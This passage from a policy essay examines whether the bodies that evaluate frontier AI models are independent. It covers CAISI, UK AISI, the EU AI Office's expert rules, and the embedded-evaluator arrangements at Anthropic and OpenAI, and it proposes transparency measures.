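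Burns's removal may have made CAISI look more independent of industry while showing how little protection its head had from the White House.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST. CAISI therefore has nobody whose only job is to lead it and, if necessary, defend its findings.

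Critics of the informal reporting to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer can sincerely want a competent tester, and $10 million is very little for this work. But a body that relies on the companies it tests to lobby for its budget has a financial reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they never pay it.

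### The British and European bodies

UK AISI's early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Their experience helps explain why developers take the institute seriously. It also means some staff have friends at the companies they test and may own shares in them.

Companies help fund UK AISI's wider work. In July 2025 the British government announced that Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a UK AISI programme that funds outside research, and that Amazon would contribute computing credits. This money doesn't pay for the institute's tests of models, so the conflict of interest is indirect, but a manager who wants the programme to continue might hesitate to publish a harsh report on one of its backers.

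UK AISI is most independent in its tests, because it builds many of them itself. It is weaker on access, as the 17-day interruption in September 2026 showed. It may also face pressure because it sits inside a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, though outsiders can't easily tell whether ministers have ever changed a report.

The AI Office has a much firmer legal right of access, but it is part of the European Commission, which promotes AI as well as regulating it. According to the Commission, the brief of the office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, covers "innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". Testing can support adoption, since customers may trust a model more if someone competent has tested it, but the two tasks conflict when a test result would keep a popular model off the European market.

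Court review protects developers if the Commission acts without good reason. It is much less useful when the Commission decides not to test a model, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute, because very few outsiders would know that officials had considered a test, and even fewer would have grounds to sue.

### The EU test for outside experts

The AI Office has few technical staff, so the independence of its evaluations will often depend on the outside experts it appoints. Under Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission must consider these points when it judges whether an expert is independent of developers:

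- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a developer;
- whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before;
- whether the expert has had contracts with the developer under evaluation, or any other, over at least the previous 12 months.

Each expert must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission only has to take the three points into account, so a recent contract does not automatically rule someone out. This flexibility helps when so few people have the necessary skills, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the officials who need the expert.

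A developer can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert fails the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" show that the expert fails them. This high bar should discourage objections meant only to cause delay. (The regulation mistakenly cites paragraph 4 of Article 3 for these observations, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5.) The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or who fails to protect confidential information.

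A developer has reason to use its right to object against an expert who seems too critical, but not against one who is too friendly. The firm whose complaint led to the evaluation might notice that an expert is too friendly, but Article 3 gives it no right to object.

Article 3 also has no rule about what experts do after an evaluation, so an expert could start work for the developer within days. By contrast, the same regulation covers outside advisers who read the Commission's file on a developer's behalf. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. A similar duty for the Commission's own experts would be easy to add.

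It is unclear whether "shared ownership" covers an individual who holds shares in a developer, although the declaration of interest ought to reveal those shares. Friendships, shared offices, a common source of charitable funding and dependence on the Commission itself could also fall outside the criteria. An expert who earns a living from Commission contracts may be reluctant to disappoint the Commission. The regulation does not specify whether earlier appointments should count for or against an expert.

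### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing private evaluators into their offices. The AI Office is considering the same method, so the terms these evaluators accepted are a useful guide for anyone drafting rules for a state body.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. METR may disclose any such removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

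Anthropic soon used this right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

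The amount of redaction is a poor measure of independence, though, because an evaluator with deeper access will usually have more to leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) had reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of that report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

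OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week project with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and acknowledges that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

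Some of the publication terms are also stricter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule keeps mistaken gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that rely on what its staff said.

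NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry may well keep quiet as a result. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

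Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a danger in such a model, it could still tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce has some useful protections. It takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, and Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, but only after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These terms also improve on OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

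Goodfire is harder to call an independent evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but a later offer could still tempt its owners.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

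Under Anthropic's fairly strict definition of independence, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is debatable whether Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, meets this standard. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

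Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but the team that does the evaluations might not. Its managers will also know that an unfavorable report could damage Accenture's wider business relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's budget. If government bodies stay small, they may come to depend on tests, tools and staff from firms that developers have funded.

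Companies pay their financial auditors, so payment alone cannot disqualify an evaluator. But financial auditors work under rules set by others. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms. No comparable rules exist for AI auditors, including the ones that six companies promised to hire by 31 December under the White House accord.

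New York's RAISE Act avoids part of the problem by charging developers fees to fund a state office. Developers still pay, but they can't choose the office's staff or end its contract after a bad report. A state could fund private auditors the same way, by collecting the fees and assigning an auditor to each developer.

### Skill and shared blind spots

People who have trained the most capable models know how those models fail and how a developer might make a test too easy, even unintentionally. Most of these people work, or have worked, for a handful of companies. A body that refused to hire them would be formally independent but might miss a dangerous ability. The developer could then cite the result as evidence that the model is safe.

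Similar reasoning supports putting evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on both the finished model, which is what outsiders usually test, and the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but the argument is sound.

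In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR is too small to be a meaningful check and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

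The lack of authority seems the most serious of these objections, because a bank examiner can stay when the bank wants them to leave, and an evaluator without authority cannot. Social ties are more of a problem for the choice of tests than for the evaluators' honesty. People who trained in the same companies and read the same research tend to worry about the same dangers. For example, they may look hard for a model that deceives its developer but never think to check how it treats a hospital's patients. Problems can be missed this way without anyone suppressing a finding, and rules about money or shares would not prevent it.

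A new body can reduce the risk by also hiring people who investigate accidents, defend networks or run hospitals, and by publishing a list of the dangers it has not tested for. It can also bar staff who came from a developer from testing that developer for a year or two. There are about five leading developers, so someone barred from testing one could still test the other four.

### The record that would settle it

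The answers to these questions show where pressure could come from, but not whether a body will give in to it. Judging that requires a record of difficult cases, and the state bodies are too young to have much of one. The AI Office has had its powers for four months and has published no evaluation. CAISI no longer publishes reports on its evaluations. UK AISI has the longest record, but outsiders see its finished reports and not the discussions behind them.

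A short record of reviews is weak evidence of whether a body is independent, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose an independent body would disagree with the developer in one review out of five, and a body under the developer's influence in one out of 50. The chance that a body agrees with the developer in all *n* reviews is then 0.8^*n* if it is independent and 0.98^*n* if it is not.

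| Reviews, all agreeing with the developer | Chance if independent | Chance if under influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 10 | 11 per cent | 82 per cent |

Three friendly reviews are therefore weak grounds for suspicion, while ten are much stronger. A single published disagreement would be ten times as likely from an independent body as from one under pressure. This calculation holds only if the body publishes every review, but a body under pressure might withhold the unfavorable ones.

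Private evaluators have already published some disagreements with developers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. These disagreements are evidence against Gyges's view. But METR also agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, which probably made the review easier for Anthropic to accept.

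A finding is also stronger evidence of independence if it is unwelcome to the body's own government. CAISI's low scores for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro suited the US government, so they are no evidence that CAISI could publish something the White House disliked. A critical report on an American company close to the administration would be much better evidence. For UK AISI, similar evidence would be a finding that upset a company whose investment ministers were trying to attract. For the AI Office, it would be a test that the office carried out despite pressure over trade.

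A new body could start building this record with its first evaluation. It could publish the developer's written objections alongside each report, and list every change a company or minister asked for and whether the body agreed to it. It could also publish where its senior staff go when they leave. Most of this would cost almost nothing. Secret details could stay out of the public version as long as a parliamentary committee or a court could see them.
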